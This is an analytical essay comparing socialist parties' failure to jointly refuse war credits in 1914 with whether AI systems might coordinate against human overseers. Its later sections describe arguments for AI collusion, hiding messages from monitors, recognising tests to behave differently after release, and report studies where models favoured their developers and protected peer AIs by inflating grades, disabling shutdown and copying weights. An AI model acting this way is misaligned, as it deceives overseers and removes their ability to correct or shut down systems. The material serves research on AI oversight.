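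Herreros is referring to Hermann Müller's visit of 1 August, and he believes Müller promised a German No vote in return for a French one. Buse, in *Ebert and the Coming of World War I*, says Müller went to tell the French that the International's congress could not meet in Paris. Buse relies on an explanation Müller published in March 1915, when the SPD had been supporting the war for seven months and a failed offer of joint refusal would have been embarrassing. An old encyclopaedia entry, *Hermann Muller*, calls the trip a "desperate mission" to find out whether the two parties could act together, and claims that his report did much to determine the German vote. That is doubtful, because the deputies who attended the caucus disagreed about whether he had reported before they voted. Müller and the French socialist Pierre Renaudel later quarrelled over how to interpret the visit, and Bauer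 (2018) devotes a section of *Die transnationale Zusammenarbeit sozialistischer Parteien in der Zwischenkriegszeit* to the dispute. The quarrel supports Herreros on one point, that an envoy who could not bind his party left a great deal open to interpretation.

A more convincing signal would have had to put a chauvinist party at some disadvantage. A public announcement by the SPD executive on 1 August that it would recommend a No vote would have angered the government at once, and a party that meant to vote Yes would have had little reason to provoke that anger. The executive made no such announcement, and by 2 August the leaders of the caucus were recommending approval.

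### What the deputies wanted

The model depends on both parties having preferred a joint refusal, so Herreros collects evidence that they did. He notes that the centre of the SPD regularly defeated nationalist resolutions from its right wing, as at the Jena congress of 1911, and that in May 1914 its deputies called in the Reichstag for closer relations with France. On 29 August, four weeks into the war, the executive agreed to use its influence to get France mild peace terms. French socialist newspapers described the enemy as Germany's ruling class rather than its people. They even paid tribute to a leading SPD member who had died in battle, presumably Ludwig Frank, who had gathered the right wing's pledges to break discipline.

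The tribute to Frank shows the weakness of this evidence. A socialist could feel friendly towards the other side and sincerely want peace without wanting his party to refuse money for the war once it had begun. David, who did as much as anyone to secure the German Yes vote, told a fellow deputy on 4 August that overthrowing the Tsar would be worth a war, but that it was distressing to have to fight the Western powers as well. He was not hostile to France, but nothing suggests that a refusal by the French socialists would have changed his vote.

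The caucus figures support the same point about the party as a whole. Herreros treats the SPD as a single player with one type, but 92 deputies decided its vote, and 14 of them opposed the credits. If the thirty or so who were ready to break discipline would have voted Yes anyway, about 48 remain who might have been waiting for assurance. For No to win a majority, 33 of them would have had to change their votes on news of a French refusal. Those whose reasons are on record were mostly worried about something else. Molkenbuhr was thinking of the Tsar, and Kautsky wanted guarantees from Berlin, not Paris. Südekum had ruled out a strike in his letter to the Chancellor before anyone had asked the French what they would do.

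The French made a similar distinction. Their answer to Müller depended on whether Germany attacked, and the SPD could not have prevented an attack by voting No. Herreros does have evidence that the French distrusted the Germans. French trade unionists tended to imagine German workers as a disciplined army under authoritarian leaders, and the German delegate Sassenbach told the CGT's 1910 congress that the differences between the two movements came from mutual ignorance. But this distrust concerned German workers' willingness to disobey, which mattered much more for a strike than for a vote in parliament. Herreros offers no comparable evidence that the Germans distrusted the French.

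If Mulholland is right that socialists were applying an old doctrine in August 1914, many of them were neither internationalists nor chauvinists in Herreros's sense. A deputy who believed that his country was under attack broke no principle by voting Yes, so *r* was zero for him. He might even have thought it wrong to vote No. If acting against that belief counted as a loss of 3 in the example, on top of the 5 he expected to suffer from the government, he would have had to be certain of a French refusal for voting No to be even as good as voting Yes.

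Herreros also leaves out what a party could gain from its government by voting Yes. German History in Documents and Images' *The Socialists Support the War (August 4, 1914)* notes that the vote earned the SPD greater political legitimacy and social acceptance. A reward of 2 for voting Yes would raise the threshold in the example from 50 to 75 per cent. Raising *c* by 2 would have the same effect, so the formula gives the same result whether deputies feared prison or hoped for reform. Both motives were present. Buse notes that the SPD had learned in 1910 that its organisation might be destroyed and its leaders arrested despite their parliamentary immunity. In France, according to Herreros, the war minister, Adolphe Messimy, said "Give me the guillotine and I guarantee victory" in response to reports of socialist protests.

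The largest gap concerns the value of a joint refusal. Neither party could block the credits, so there must be some other reason why refusing together was worth much more than refusing alone. Herreros suggests that a joint No could have been the first step towards strikes and demonstrations in both countries. But according to Buse, Haase had written to Vaillant in May 1914 that the SPD executive had unanimously rejected the idea of a general strike. Herreros adds, following Luxemburg, that workers would soon tire of the war and remember who had opposed it. But they would have remembered a party that refused alone just as well, so this gives neither party a reason to wait for the other. If a joint No would not have led to strikes or demonstrations, *a* was not much larger than *b*. If *a* is reduced from 10 to 5 in the example, a joint refusal is worth 0 while a Yes is still worth 1, so the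 SPD would vote Yes even if it were certain that the French would refuse.

The coordination model would suit a general strike much better than it suits the vote. Plekhanov's objection applied only to a one-sided strike, while a strike on both sides might have hindered the war. Each party therefore had a strong reason to strike only if the other did. In Haupt's terms, lack of assurance that the other side would act is a good explanation of the International's failure to prevent the war, but a weaker one of its collapse, when the parties voted for war credits.

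### Choosing between class and nation

An alternative explanation is that the parties and their voters did not want a joint refusal once the war had come. Smaldone writes that nationalism turned out to be much more powerful than most socialists had expected. This does not explain why people who had thought of themselves as workers in July thought of themselves as Germans or Frenchmen in August. The economist Moses Shayo offers a mechanism in *A Model of Social Identity with an Application to Political Economy* (2009). He designed it to explain why poorer voters want less redistribution in some democracies than in others, and he mentions the First World War only in a footnote.

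In Shayo's model, people belong to several groups but identify with only some of them. Identifying with a group means caring about its status and wanting to resemble its members. People are more likely to identify with a group if it has high status compared with other groups and if its typical member seems similar to them. A group's status depends on its members' wealth and on things such as national prestige. Shayo measures similarity as a distance across attributes such as income, language and accent, and gives most weight to the ones people are paying attention to at the time.

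Shayo writes a person's satisfaction as π − βd² + γS, where π is income after tax, d is the perceived distance from the group, S is the group's status, and β and γ are the weights on distance and status. A worker identifies with his nation rather than his class if γS − βd² is larger for the nation. The formula describes which identity people tend to adopt, and he does not suppose that anyone calculates it.

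In another illustrative case, β and γ are both 1, the nation has a status of 6 and the working class has a status of 4. In peacetime a German worker mostly notices wages, housing and how his foreman treats him, so his squared distance is 5 from the nation and 1 from a working class that includes the French. The nation scores 6 − 5 = 1 and the class scores 4 − 1 = 3, so he identifies with his class. When war breaks out, he pays far more attention to nationality. He now seems closer to other Germans and further from French workers, and both squared distances become 3. The nation then scores 3 and the class 1, so he identifies with the nation, even though his expectations about how French workers will behave played no part in the change.

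Shayo differs from Herreros mainly in stating that a person may identify with a group whether or not its other members do, so in his basic model nobody needs assurance. He expects a common threat to strengthen national identification, because it makes rich and poor feel that they are in the same situation, and he notes that elites may therefore have a reason to exaggerate threats. In his footnote on the war, he suggests that a sense of common danger outweighed class feeling across Europe at first, and that by the end the gap between the poor and the war profiteers had become conspicuous enough to revive class feeling for a time. This fits the course of the war better than a fixed loyalty to the nation, which could not explain the strikes of 1917 and 1918.

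Identification can also sustain itself. In one of Shayo's examples, 70 per cent of voters earn 50 and the rest earn 150. If the poor identify with their class, they choose a tax rate of 50 per cent, which raises their class's standing and makes identifying with it more attractive. If they identify with the nation, they choose 34 per cent, and their class keeps its low standing. Two countries with identical economies could therefore settle into different patterns of identification through historical accident.

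Shayo's evidence comes from surveys of the 1990s, in which the poor took more pride in their nation than the rich did in almost every democracy. In August 1914 the pattern seems to have been reversed, with the middle classes cheering while workers were mostly resigned. Shayo allows for such cases. He thinks the urban middle class in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe was more likely than the rural poor to identify with the nation, because language and geography still cut many of the poor off from it. This may explain French villages, but it is less convincing for Berlin metalworkers, who could read and had voted in national elections for forty years. The Serbian deputies are also a problem for his account, since they faced the most immediate threat and still voted No, though two deputies are weak evidence of how Serbian workers felt.

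David's case fits the model better. In December 1912 he told the Reichstag that if Austria attacked Serbia and Russia came to Serbia's aid, Germany's alliance with Austria did not oblige it to fight. Events in 1914 followed almost exactly that course. Yet by 1915 he was calling the alliance of Britain, France and Russia a syndicate for dividing up the world and insisting that they had been the aggressors. The editors of his diary believe his earlier view was his own conviction and that the national mood clouded his judgement during the war. But they also stress that he saw the war as his party's chance of recognition, and he may have talked himself into the government's version because it served that aim.

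### Telling distrust from disloyalty

Herreros and Shayo would both expect a Yes vote on 4 August, so the result doesn't show which of them is right. They differ over what would have changed it. If the parties lacked trust, credible news of a refusal across the border should have swayed them. If they had come to identify with their nations, that news should have mattered little, while an end to the danger or a new grievance against employers should have mattered a lot.

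Private papers from before the vote would be the best evidence. A deputy who was waiting for assurance should have been asking what the other party would do, and should have wanted each party to promise to vote against the credits if the other did. The ISB's silence about this on 29 July proves little, because most delegates still expected peace. The caucus of 3 August is better evidence, because the war had started. Ledebour's delight at the hope of a French refusal does not help Herreros, because Ledebour already opposed the credits. A letter or diary in which one of the 78 said he would have voted No if the French had done the same would strongly support Herreros, but he cites none.

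How far a party went beyond voting Yes also helps show why it voted that way. An internationalist party that voted Yes only because it doubted that foreign parties would vote No should have done the least that would keep it safe. Herreros gives his parties only two choices, but the real ones could also abstain, which would probably have been less risky than voting No. Neither the SPD nor the SFIO abstained, and the French ministers and the Austrian party's newspaper went well beyond what safety required. Distrust of foreign comrades does not easily explain such eagerness.

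Conformity blurs the contrast somewhat. *Social Identity and Economic Policy* (Shayo 2019), a later review, describes evidence that people who identify with a group tend to follow its norms as well as favour its members. A worker who still identified with his class would then have looked to other socialists for how to behave, and in August 1914 he saw the German deputies vote unanimously for the credits. If the 14 opponents had voted No in public, he would have seen that a socialist could refuse. His loyalty would have depended partly on what he saw other socialists do, so the problem of assurance still applies.

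The demonstrations of late July offer some support for Herreros. The German protests had encouraged Rosmer and probably other French militants. But demonstrating was far less risky than defying a government at war, so the threshold for joining was lower. After December 1915, the French opposition knew that twenty German deputies had publicly voted against war credits, yet Longuet's minority kept voting for French ones. They seem to have been motivated more by national defence than by a lack of trust, since the German army was still on French soil. However, the twenty German votes fell well short of the joint refusal in Herreros's model.

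## The argument applied to AI systems

A socialist party could have voted for war credits in August 1914 because it doubted that socialist parties abroad would vote against them, or because it no longer saw itself as being on the same side as those parties. Either problem could also prevent solidarity among AI systems. They share a position under human control, but they might be unable to trust one another, or their ties to developers, nations and tasks might influence their behavior more than that shared position does.

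Most published arguments on this subject appear in blog posts and forum discussions and mainly concern systems that nobody has built yet. The writers describe AIs as "wanting" and "trusting" things, but their arguments require only that a system consistently act to bring about some outcomes rather than others, whether or not it feels anything.

### The case for a common front

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued on his blog Cold Takes that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if they worked together. He reasoned that training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money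 to rent more machines. They would still need a place to run where nobody could switch them off. Karnofsky thought they could get one by recruiting human allies or by hiding their activity on a company's servers.

A common objection is that rival AIs in different hands would keep each other in check. Karnofsky replied that this would not help if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans, however many companies owned the AIs. He compared the AIs to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids isolated and hopeless attacks until it sees a chance to rise together. Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would solve this assurance problem to ask what would follow, and left open whether they actually would. The usual reason to expect coordination is that developers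 train their systems in similar ways, so the systems may share many goals or find it easier to deal with one another than with humans.

Ruthenis (2023) argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that AI systems could ally against humans even if their goals differ. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Ruthenis imagines many of them, about equally capable and each misaligned in its own way. Some people hope to play such systems off against each other, for example by having one supervise another. Ruthenis summarises several well-known reasons this might fail once the systems became much more intelligent than people.

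One argument is that AI systems should reason more alike as they get better at reasoning, since there are only so many good ways to do it. Each system could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. A system that decided to conspire and share the gains honestly could expect the rest to decide the same, even if they never exchanged a message. Humans would be left out because they couldn't follow this reasoning and the systems couldn't predict them as precisely.

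The systems might also build a successor whose goals were a weighted mixture of their own. If one system's goal was to make red paperclips and another's was to make blue ones, the successor might make 70 per cent red and 30 per cent blue, depending on the systems' relative power. Each system could inspect the successor before handing anything over. In Brussels, Jaurès could not inspect Haase's beliefs and had to take his word. Systems under supervision might also hide messages in ordinary output, through slightly odd phrasing or programming habits that no human would notice.

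Ruthenis finds all this plausible but thinks a simpler argument is enough. Ruthenis imagines two industrial nations arriving to colonise a small tribe's land. They hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, so its leader tries to turn them against each other. But the leader meets each of them only now and then, while they talk to each other constantly. They use the leader's offers as bargaining chips in their other disputes, they discover the scheme, and each can offer the other more than the tribe can. The tribe loses because nobody represents it at most of the meetings. Ruthenis expects humans to be in the same position among AIs that negotiate faster and more precisely than people can.

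Others have argued that AIs that did not care about humans would all benefit from a pact to get rid of people and divide what people had owned. Economists would call this a Pareto improvement for the group, because none of the AIs would be worse off. Ruthless companies and states have never had this option, because the people who run them also need food and clean air.

But a pact can benefit all its members and still break down if someone offers one of them a better deal. Suppose two AIs and one human side are competing for 100 units of resources, and any two of the three can defeat the third. The AIs agree to take 50 each. The humans, who would get nothing, can offer one AI 60 and keep 40, which leaves both better off than under the pact. The abandoned AI can then offer its former partner 70 and keep 30. Whoever is left out can always offer one of the others a better deal, so no division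 is stable.

The AIs' pact would hold only if humans could not compete in this bidding. Humans might be too weak for their help to matter, too slow to make offers (as Ruthenis expects), or unable to make a promise an AI would have reason to trust. The argument is therefore strongest for superintelligent systems that no longer need anyone's servers, and much weaker while people control the electricity and the machines.

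### The case for division

One critic of Karnofsky thought it unlikely that "AI workers of the world unite" would be how things went wrong. To unite, the systems would have to want to coordinate, be willing to take the risk and be able to do it. Companies will probably watch their AI workers using other AIs and tools that examine a system's inner workings. Most methods that let AIs trust each other would also help these overseers. If the systems email each other, an overseer can read the messages, or pose as one of the systems and ask about the plan. If examining a system's inner workings can prove its intentions, its own developer is better placed to do so than a rival company's system is.

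Suppose an AI has to approach others one by one, and 5 per cent of those it approaches are decoys or will report it. Its chance of recruiting 20 without exposure is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. For 50 it is about 8 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, but at any similar rate a conspiracy on Karnofsky's scale would almost certainly be exposed if it had to grow this way.

Karnofsky answered that nobody should take powerful methods of oversight for granted. The critic replied that the point depended only on the two problems being connected, however powerful the methods were. If AIs could easily trust each other, people could also check them more easily. This seems right for systems about as capable as their overseers. It is less convincing for systems that can fool their overseers, since they could also exchange messages the overseers could not read, or predict each other without communicating.

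One reader of Ruthenis's essay objected that the colonial powers did fight each other and that native peoples took sides. The reader thought that the Cherokee had fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, partly because of the allies they chose. Ruthenis asked how often clever attempts to play both sides had left the colonised better off, and nobody produced a good example. There is historical evidence for both views. European governments divided most of Africa with little fighting among themselves, but they went to war with one another in 1914. That war did not free the colonies, and it drew in large numbers of Africans and Indians as soldiers and labourers.

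The same reader expected AIs whose goals partly matched human ones to rally to the human side, as the Allies had rallied around democracy in the Second World War, and to force the others into an opposing coalition. Another reader pointed out that much commercial software keeps no memory of past requests. A system that drew up a treatment plan and checked the stability of a building a moment later would not know who had asked or whether anyone was watching, and would have little chance to conspire. This argument applies less to agents that work for hours and keep notes than to systems that answer single requests.

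Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, expects future conflicts to have AIs and humans on both sides, rather than AIs against humans, though not necessarily along today's national lines. He argues that a system can only be misaligned relative to someone. If an AI escaped from an American company and helped North Korea, Americans would call it misaligned, but North Korea could say the same of an AI that served the United States. He thinks wars break out mainly because the institutions that keep the peace have failed, and that agents with very different values can live under the same law. One objection is that the AI in his example could escape only because its developer had failed to control it, so solving the technical problem of control would have prevented the political conflict.

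In the discussion of *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, one contributor argues that war is usually more destructive and riskier than trade, so parties that are well informed and able to negotiate should normally reach a settlement, however different their values are. Goldstein starts from the same theory in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* but is more pessimistic. Parties fight when they disagree about who would win or cannot rely on each other's promises. He thinks both are likely between AIs and humans, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and a side that is quickly gaining strength has little reason to keep to terms it accepted when it was weaker.

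Goldstein thinks AIs could act together without first forming a government. They might begin with strikes at companies that employ AI workers, then pool money, vote online and protect each other from attack. Even without such institutions, they might fight civil wars inside existing states. But the obstacles he finds to agreement between AIs and humans would also hinder a pact among AIs. If one company's system was improving much faster than another's, the slower system would have reason to expect the faster one to break the pact once it no longer needed help. Building a successor system that both could inspect would solve this, but only if they could do so before the stronger side changed its plans.

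### Colonial powers or socialist parties

Nobody appears to have applied the collapse of the Second International to AI systems in print, and no specialist in either field appears to have tested the comparison between socialist parties and AI systems. The closest discussions concern states. Current Affairs, for example, criticises a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that democracies should form an "entente", a word that recalls the alliance of Britain, France and Russia before 1914.

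The comparison with 1914 differs from the colonial analogy in how much power the AI is assumed to have. The colonial powers had their own armies and were much stronger than the peoples they exploited. The socialist parties had millions of supporters, but their governments controlled the police, the railways and the army. An AI that runs on its developer's machines, and that the developer can alter at any time, is more like a socialist party, while a superintelligence with its own factories would be more like a colonial power. The events of 1914 are therefore more informative about the period before any AI is that strong.

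Workers also had more in common than misaligned AIs would. A pay rise for a French miner usually did a German miner little harm, and socialists everywhere wanted much the same kind of society. AIs with different goals might share only an opponent, and after defeating it they would compete for the same resources. Their shared position therefore gives them less reason for solidarity than Marxists thought workers had.

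| Condition | Socialist parties in 1914 | AI systems | Compared with 1914, joint action looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of a shared position | Congresses, newspapers and unions taught it for a generation | Systems can learn about it from human writing, but no movement of their own teaches solidarity | Harder, unless training produces solidarity by accident |
| Benefits from one's own side | Votes, social insurance, legal newspapers and, for some, cabinet posts | Computing power and continued use, from a developer who also shapes the system's goals | Harder |
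| Cost of acting alone | Prison, censorship and the loss of the organisation | Retraining, replacement or shutdown, which matter only if the system acts to avoid them | Uncertain |
| Knowledge of others' choices | One envoy without authority and almost no news from across the border | Copies may predict each other, but rivals' systems have little to go on | Easier among copies, harder between developers |
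| Time | Nine days from the ultimatum to mobilisation, then three to the vote | Messages take seconds, and a system that avoided detection might wait for months | Easier |
| The authorities' foreknowledge | Public speeches and Südekum's letter | Developers can test systems, read their messages and examine them before use | Harder, if the tests are reliable |

The International treated unity as something it had to work for, at one congress after another. AI systems have no congresses and no long record of acting together across different companies. But a language model trained on human writing will have processed many descriptions of its own position, including predictions that AIs will unite. It can probably describe that position better than most workers could describe theirs in 1889. Describing a shared interest is different from acting on it, as the socialist parties showed when they voted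 for war credits in 1914.

Acting alone could also have a different result for an AI system than it did for Liebknecht. The German state could imprison him, but nobody could change his opinions, and his lone vote against the war credits encouraged others. If an AI system refused an order, its developer could retrain it so that later versions complied, and the refusal might disappear before other systems could learn from it. But a company might have built so much of its business on one model that it could not withdraw it quickly, which would give the system some of the bargaining power that railwaymen and miners had.

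### Developers, nations and deployments

In 1914, most of a worker's ties to his own side came through his country. AI systems have several ties that can conflict, so asking only whether they would unite or divide is misleading.

The tie to a developer is likely to be the strongest. A system depends on its developer for computing power, and the developer trains it to follow certain instructions and can alter it if it doesn't follow them. The developer also has far more control over what shapes the system than anyone had over a German worker, whose outlook came from his school, family, union, newspaper and the army, which often disagreed with one another. If training works as intended, the system should be much more loyal than a conscript. If training fails, the tie rests mostly on dependence and the threat of retraining, which might not keep a system loyal once it found another source of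 computing power.

Goldstein suggests making this relationship less one-sided by giving AI systems citizenship or by setting up a democratic AI state, so that the systems would have something to lose from a war with humanity. According to the integration thesis, Bismarck's insurance laws and the right to vote in Reichstag elections gave German workers something to lose too, but they also gave them a reason to support their government in a war against workers from other countries. Rights granted by a single state might therefore make AIs safer only for that state's citizens, and not for its enemies.

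An AI system's tie to a nation is usually weaker and indirect. A model may have users in dozens of countries, none of which is its home as France was Jaurès's. A government would act on the model through the company that owns it, by law, contract or requisition. In a war, it could order the company to cut off users in enemy countries and retrain the system for military work. This would be a kind of mobilisation, except that the system would not need persuading if the retraining succeeded.

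Governments would have less control over open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained system for anyone to download. The same model could serve armies on both sides of a war, and its developer could not recall it. Something similar happened to the Poles in 1914. They had no state of their own, so the German, Austrian and Russian armies conscripted them, and they fought one another despite their common language and history.

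A deployment is a particular use of a system, with its own instructions, tools and user. A system's tie to its deployment may last only a few minutes, but it often determines what the system does. Copies of one model can negotiate for both the buyer and the seller, or look for weaknesses in a network that other copies are defending. Lawyers may be the nearest human equivalent. Prosecutors and defence lawyers have the same training, use the same jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one defendant, yet most do their jobs. This is some evidence against Ruthenis's argument that parties who communicate most will conspire against everyone else. But lawyers work under rules that other people enforce, and they could hardly get rid of their clients and keep the fees, whereas a group of very powerful AIs might be able to get rid of the people they work for and keep what those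 people provided.

These ties suggest that AI systems would divide differently in different conflicts, and the systems need not be hostile to each other to do so. In a dispute between two companies in the same country, they would probably divide by developer. In a war between states, they would probably divide by nation, with open-weight models on both sides. In an ordinary lawsuit, they would divide according to which side had deployed them, and the opposing systems might be identical.

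### Copies that decide alike

Copies of one AI model start with the same training and tend to respond similarly to the same situation. A copy that would refuse an order can therefore reasonably expect other copies given the same order to refuse too. They would not need to send an envoy or approach anyone, so they could avoid the decoys in the earlier calculation. The SPD and the SFIO had no such basis for predicting each other's actions, and even the SPD's own deputies disagreed in the caucus.

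This advantage is smaller between models from different developers. Similar training makes similar decisions more likely but does not guarantee them, just as a socialist's faction did not determine his position on the war. *Moments of Decision*, a history of radical politics, gives the example of Kurt Eisner and Gustav Noske, both German reformists. Eisner came to oppose the war, while Noske supported it. People are less consistent than software, so their disagreements are only weak evidence about AIs.

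Even identical copies of a model might end up on opposite sides if their owners gave them different information. German and French socialists largely accepted the same doctrine of national defence, but each group relied on its own government's account of who was attacking. Two copies might be trained to refuse to help with aggression but to help with defence. If each side's officials told their copy that the enemy had attacked first, both would help their own side, without abandoning their principles or needing to distrust each other's. The copies could avoid this only by comparing evidence directly, and governments at war would have good reason to stop them.

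Similarity also helps developers. Bethmann-Hollweg had to rely on a letter from Südekum to learn what the SPD would do. A developer can test a model in the same simulated crisis thousands of times before releasing it. If one copy conspires, the developer has learned something about all of them and can retrain the model they share. A German government with that power could have rehearsed the caucus of 3 August in July and changed the deputies' minds before they met. Such testing works only if the model behaves in tests as it would in use. If the model could recognise a test, every copy might pass it and then behave differently after release.

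Fast communication would help AIs act together less than it might seem. The International Socialist Bureau's delegates sat in one room on 29 July 1914 and made no joint plan. AIs that could exchange a million messages an hour would still need to agree on an aim. Speed would be most useful to systems that already shared one, because their overseers would have less time to react.

### When the owners go to war

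The socialist parties divided because their states went to war with each other. In June 1914, French and German socialists did not yet have to choose between their governments and their comrades. The case is therefore most relevant to a conflict between the owners of AI systems, whether companies or states. It suggests that systems with a shared position may still serve opposing sides when each depends on its owner, gets its information from that owner and cannot tell what its counterparts will do.

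The collapse of 1914 is less informative about an uprising against humans in general, the scenario Karnofsky and Ruthenis have in mind. The parties had pledged to resist a war, and voting against the war credits would only have been a refusal to cooperate. An AI that refused to help its owner attack another country would be doing something similar, whereas AIs seizing power everywhere would be closer to the world revolution Lenin wanted, which the International never attempted. A group that cannot organise a joint refusal would probably find a joint revolt even harder, but this is an inference, since no one tried both in 1914.

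Division among AI systems may reassure people who fear an alliance of AIs, but systems that always obeyed their owners could be just as dangerous to the people on the other side. In 1914 division protected the governments from their own workers, at least for a few years. It did not protect the workers or anyone else, because the armies that the parties had agreed to fund killed millions of people. Südekum's letter eased the German Chancellor's fear of his own workers. A government that could test its AI systems and be nearly certain they would fight would have even less to fear from its own side.

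Barnett also allows that AI could make wars more likely for reasons unrelated to misalignment, such as faster progress in weapons. Karnofsky's own argument leads him to warn on Cold Takes that governments cannot treat AI only as a race against other countries, because moving too fast could be catastrophic for everyone. The two dangers are connected, since a government afraid of losing a race has less time to inspect its own systems, and inspection is one of the main reasons to expect that AIs could not secretly unite.

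## Evidence on AI systems' ties, 2025 and 2026

Nobody has yet seen a war between the owners of powerful AI systems, but researchers can test whether a language model favours the company that built it, or spares another model when following orders would lead to that model's shutdown. Most such tests record how a model responds to a prompt, and the same response can have different causes. The model may have a stable loyalty, in which case it should favour the same side whatever language or name the experimenter gives it, even to its own disadvantage. It may instead have picked up a habit in training that appears in only some tasks, or it may be playing a part that the prompt suggests. These causes overlap, since training in some sense produces all of them, but they lead to different predictions about what the model would do in a real conflict.

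### Favouring the developer

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether 21 models from seven AI companies speak well of their own developers. They registered their plan in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. They collected 206 negative news stories about the companies, mostly from the New York Times and from links on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They then had the models discuss the stories in response to 25 types of prompt and scored how favourable each answer was. The models also discussed other companies' scandals, so that a model would not appear loyal just because its developer's scandals were milder.

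Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own companies more gently than other models did. If there were no favouritism, the chance of such a result would be below one in 100,000. They found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. A score of 1 on their scale would mean that a model was entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the others. xAI, which makes the Grok models, scored 0.15. Finke and Casper point out that no usable model could come close to 1, so 0.15 is a larger bias than it looks.

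In one of the stories, a customer had waited over a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem. Asked what the reader should do, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recommended keeping the subscription and making no significant changes. Finke and Casper chose this answer because it was unusually favourable.

A second test, in *Value Leakage* (2026), gave a different pattern. Models read a social media post, which sometimes tagged an AI company, and estimated the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 per cent higher when the post tagged Anthropic. Tagging OpenAI did not change the estimates of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The estimate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 3.9 per cent lower when the post tagged Google.

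The two studies agree about Claude but not about OpenAI's models, which favoured their developer when discussing its scandals but not when forecasting. This looks more like a habit from training than a general loyalty to the company. Finke and Casper leave open whether the companies produced the bias deliberately or by accident, or failed to prevent it. They do mention one deliberate change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation and can edit in minutes. In 2025 xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, acknowledged that someone had changed the prompt to exclude sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

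A model's preference can also depend on which model it has been told it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words and had them write one of two names next to each. On its public website, OpenAI's GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini's in 98 per cent of its choices. When the researchers reached GPT-4o through the programming interface, where no system prompt told it which model it was, the figure fell to 53 per cent, close to chance. Adding a line telling it that it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 94 per cent. When the line instead told it that it was Gemini, it favoured GPT's name only 0.2 per cent of the time.

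The preference extended to the company and its chief executive, and it influenced how models assessed job candidates and AI technologies. It even extended to Kingo, a model the researchers had invented. The researchers argue that this was not role-play, because instructing Gemini to be neutral and unbiased did not reduce its bias. This is not conclusive, since a model playing Gemini could also play a Gemini that believes it is being fair. In either case, the preference depended on the name, so an army that took over a foreign company's model might be able to redirect this kind of loyalty with one sentence. However, a model gives up nothing by choosing words, so its choices are weak evidence of how it would act.

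Developers also publish rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, tells Claude not to help or collude with other AIs, including its own copies, in unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". That passage does not mention other AIs, but it would also rule out an agenda shared by several systems. If training on such rules works, a model that refused to join other AIs would be doing what its developer trained it to do.

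A published rule is better evidence of what a developer wants than of what its model does. The constitution also states that Anthropic does not want Claude to favour the company's interests when helping users, yet Finke and Casper found that Claude models were gentler with Anthropic than with its rivals. The rule against collusion may work better, but that would have to be tested separately. None of these experiments on favouritism made a model choose between its developer and another AI system.

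### Favouring a nation

In early 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek 50 questions about international affairs. According to *Echoes of Power* (2025), each model's answers reflected the interests and perspective of the country where it was developed. But the comparison included only one model from each country, so it cannot separate the country's influence from the company's.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could separate more of the possible causes in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*. They collected 19,712 responses, in two languages, about tensions between the United States and China. Language models tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which can look like a political opinion, so the researchers paired each statement with its reverse. For example, if a model agreed both that China was more to blame than the United States for a dispute and that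 the United States was more to blame than China, the two answers cancelled out.

The developer's country, the language of the question and the issue in dispute affected a model's position about equally. Every model, including those built in the United States, leaned further towards China when asked in Mandarin. If an American and a Chinese official asked the same model the same question in their own languages, each could get an answer somewhat closer to their own government's view. A likely reason is that a model learns different things about the dispute from Chinese and English texts.

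A tie to a nation should not weaken when the language changes. These results suggest that models have absorbed national points of view, which is different from taking a side. Still, those points of view could matter in a war, as differing accounts of who had attacked did in 1914. Neither study required a model to act for or against a country, or to consider that a foreign system was, like itself, under human control.

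### Orders against a peer

A deployed AI system takes orders from its user, and some experiments test what it does when following those orders would end another AI. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies office tasks that, done properly, would lead to another AI agent's shutdown. In one task, the model had to grade financial results that showed steady losses, and the low grade they deserved would trigger the shutdown. In another, it had to move recent files off a server that was about to close and leave behind the older ones, which included the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

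Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that protecting the other agent was "not mentioned in the prompt at all". But the models did read a record of how well the other agent had cooperated with them, which included a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of ten.

All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They raised its grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or followed orders only when they expected someone to be watching. They did this more often for agents that had cooperated with them, in up to 99 per cent of runs, but also for some that had not. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 sometimes refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical. Unlike a false grade, which deceives the people in charge, an open refusal at least lets them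 know that the work has not been done.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication from later in 2026, found the same general pattern in five of the models. The rates were close to the originals for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but differed by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. In some runs, the researchers replaced the threatened AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave them a low score. Across four models, protection rates for the human and the AI did not differ significantly.

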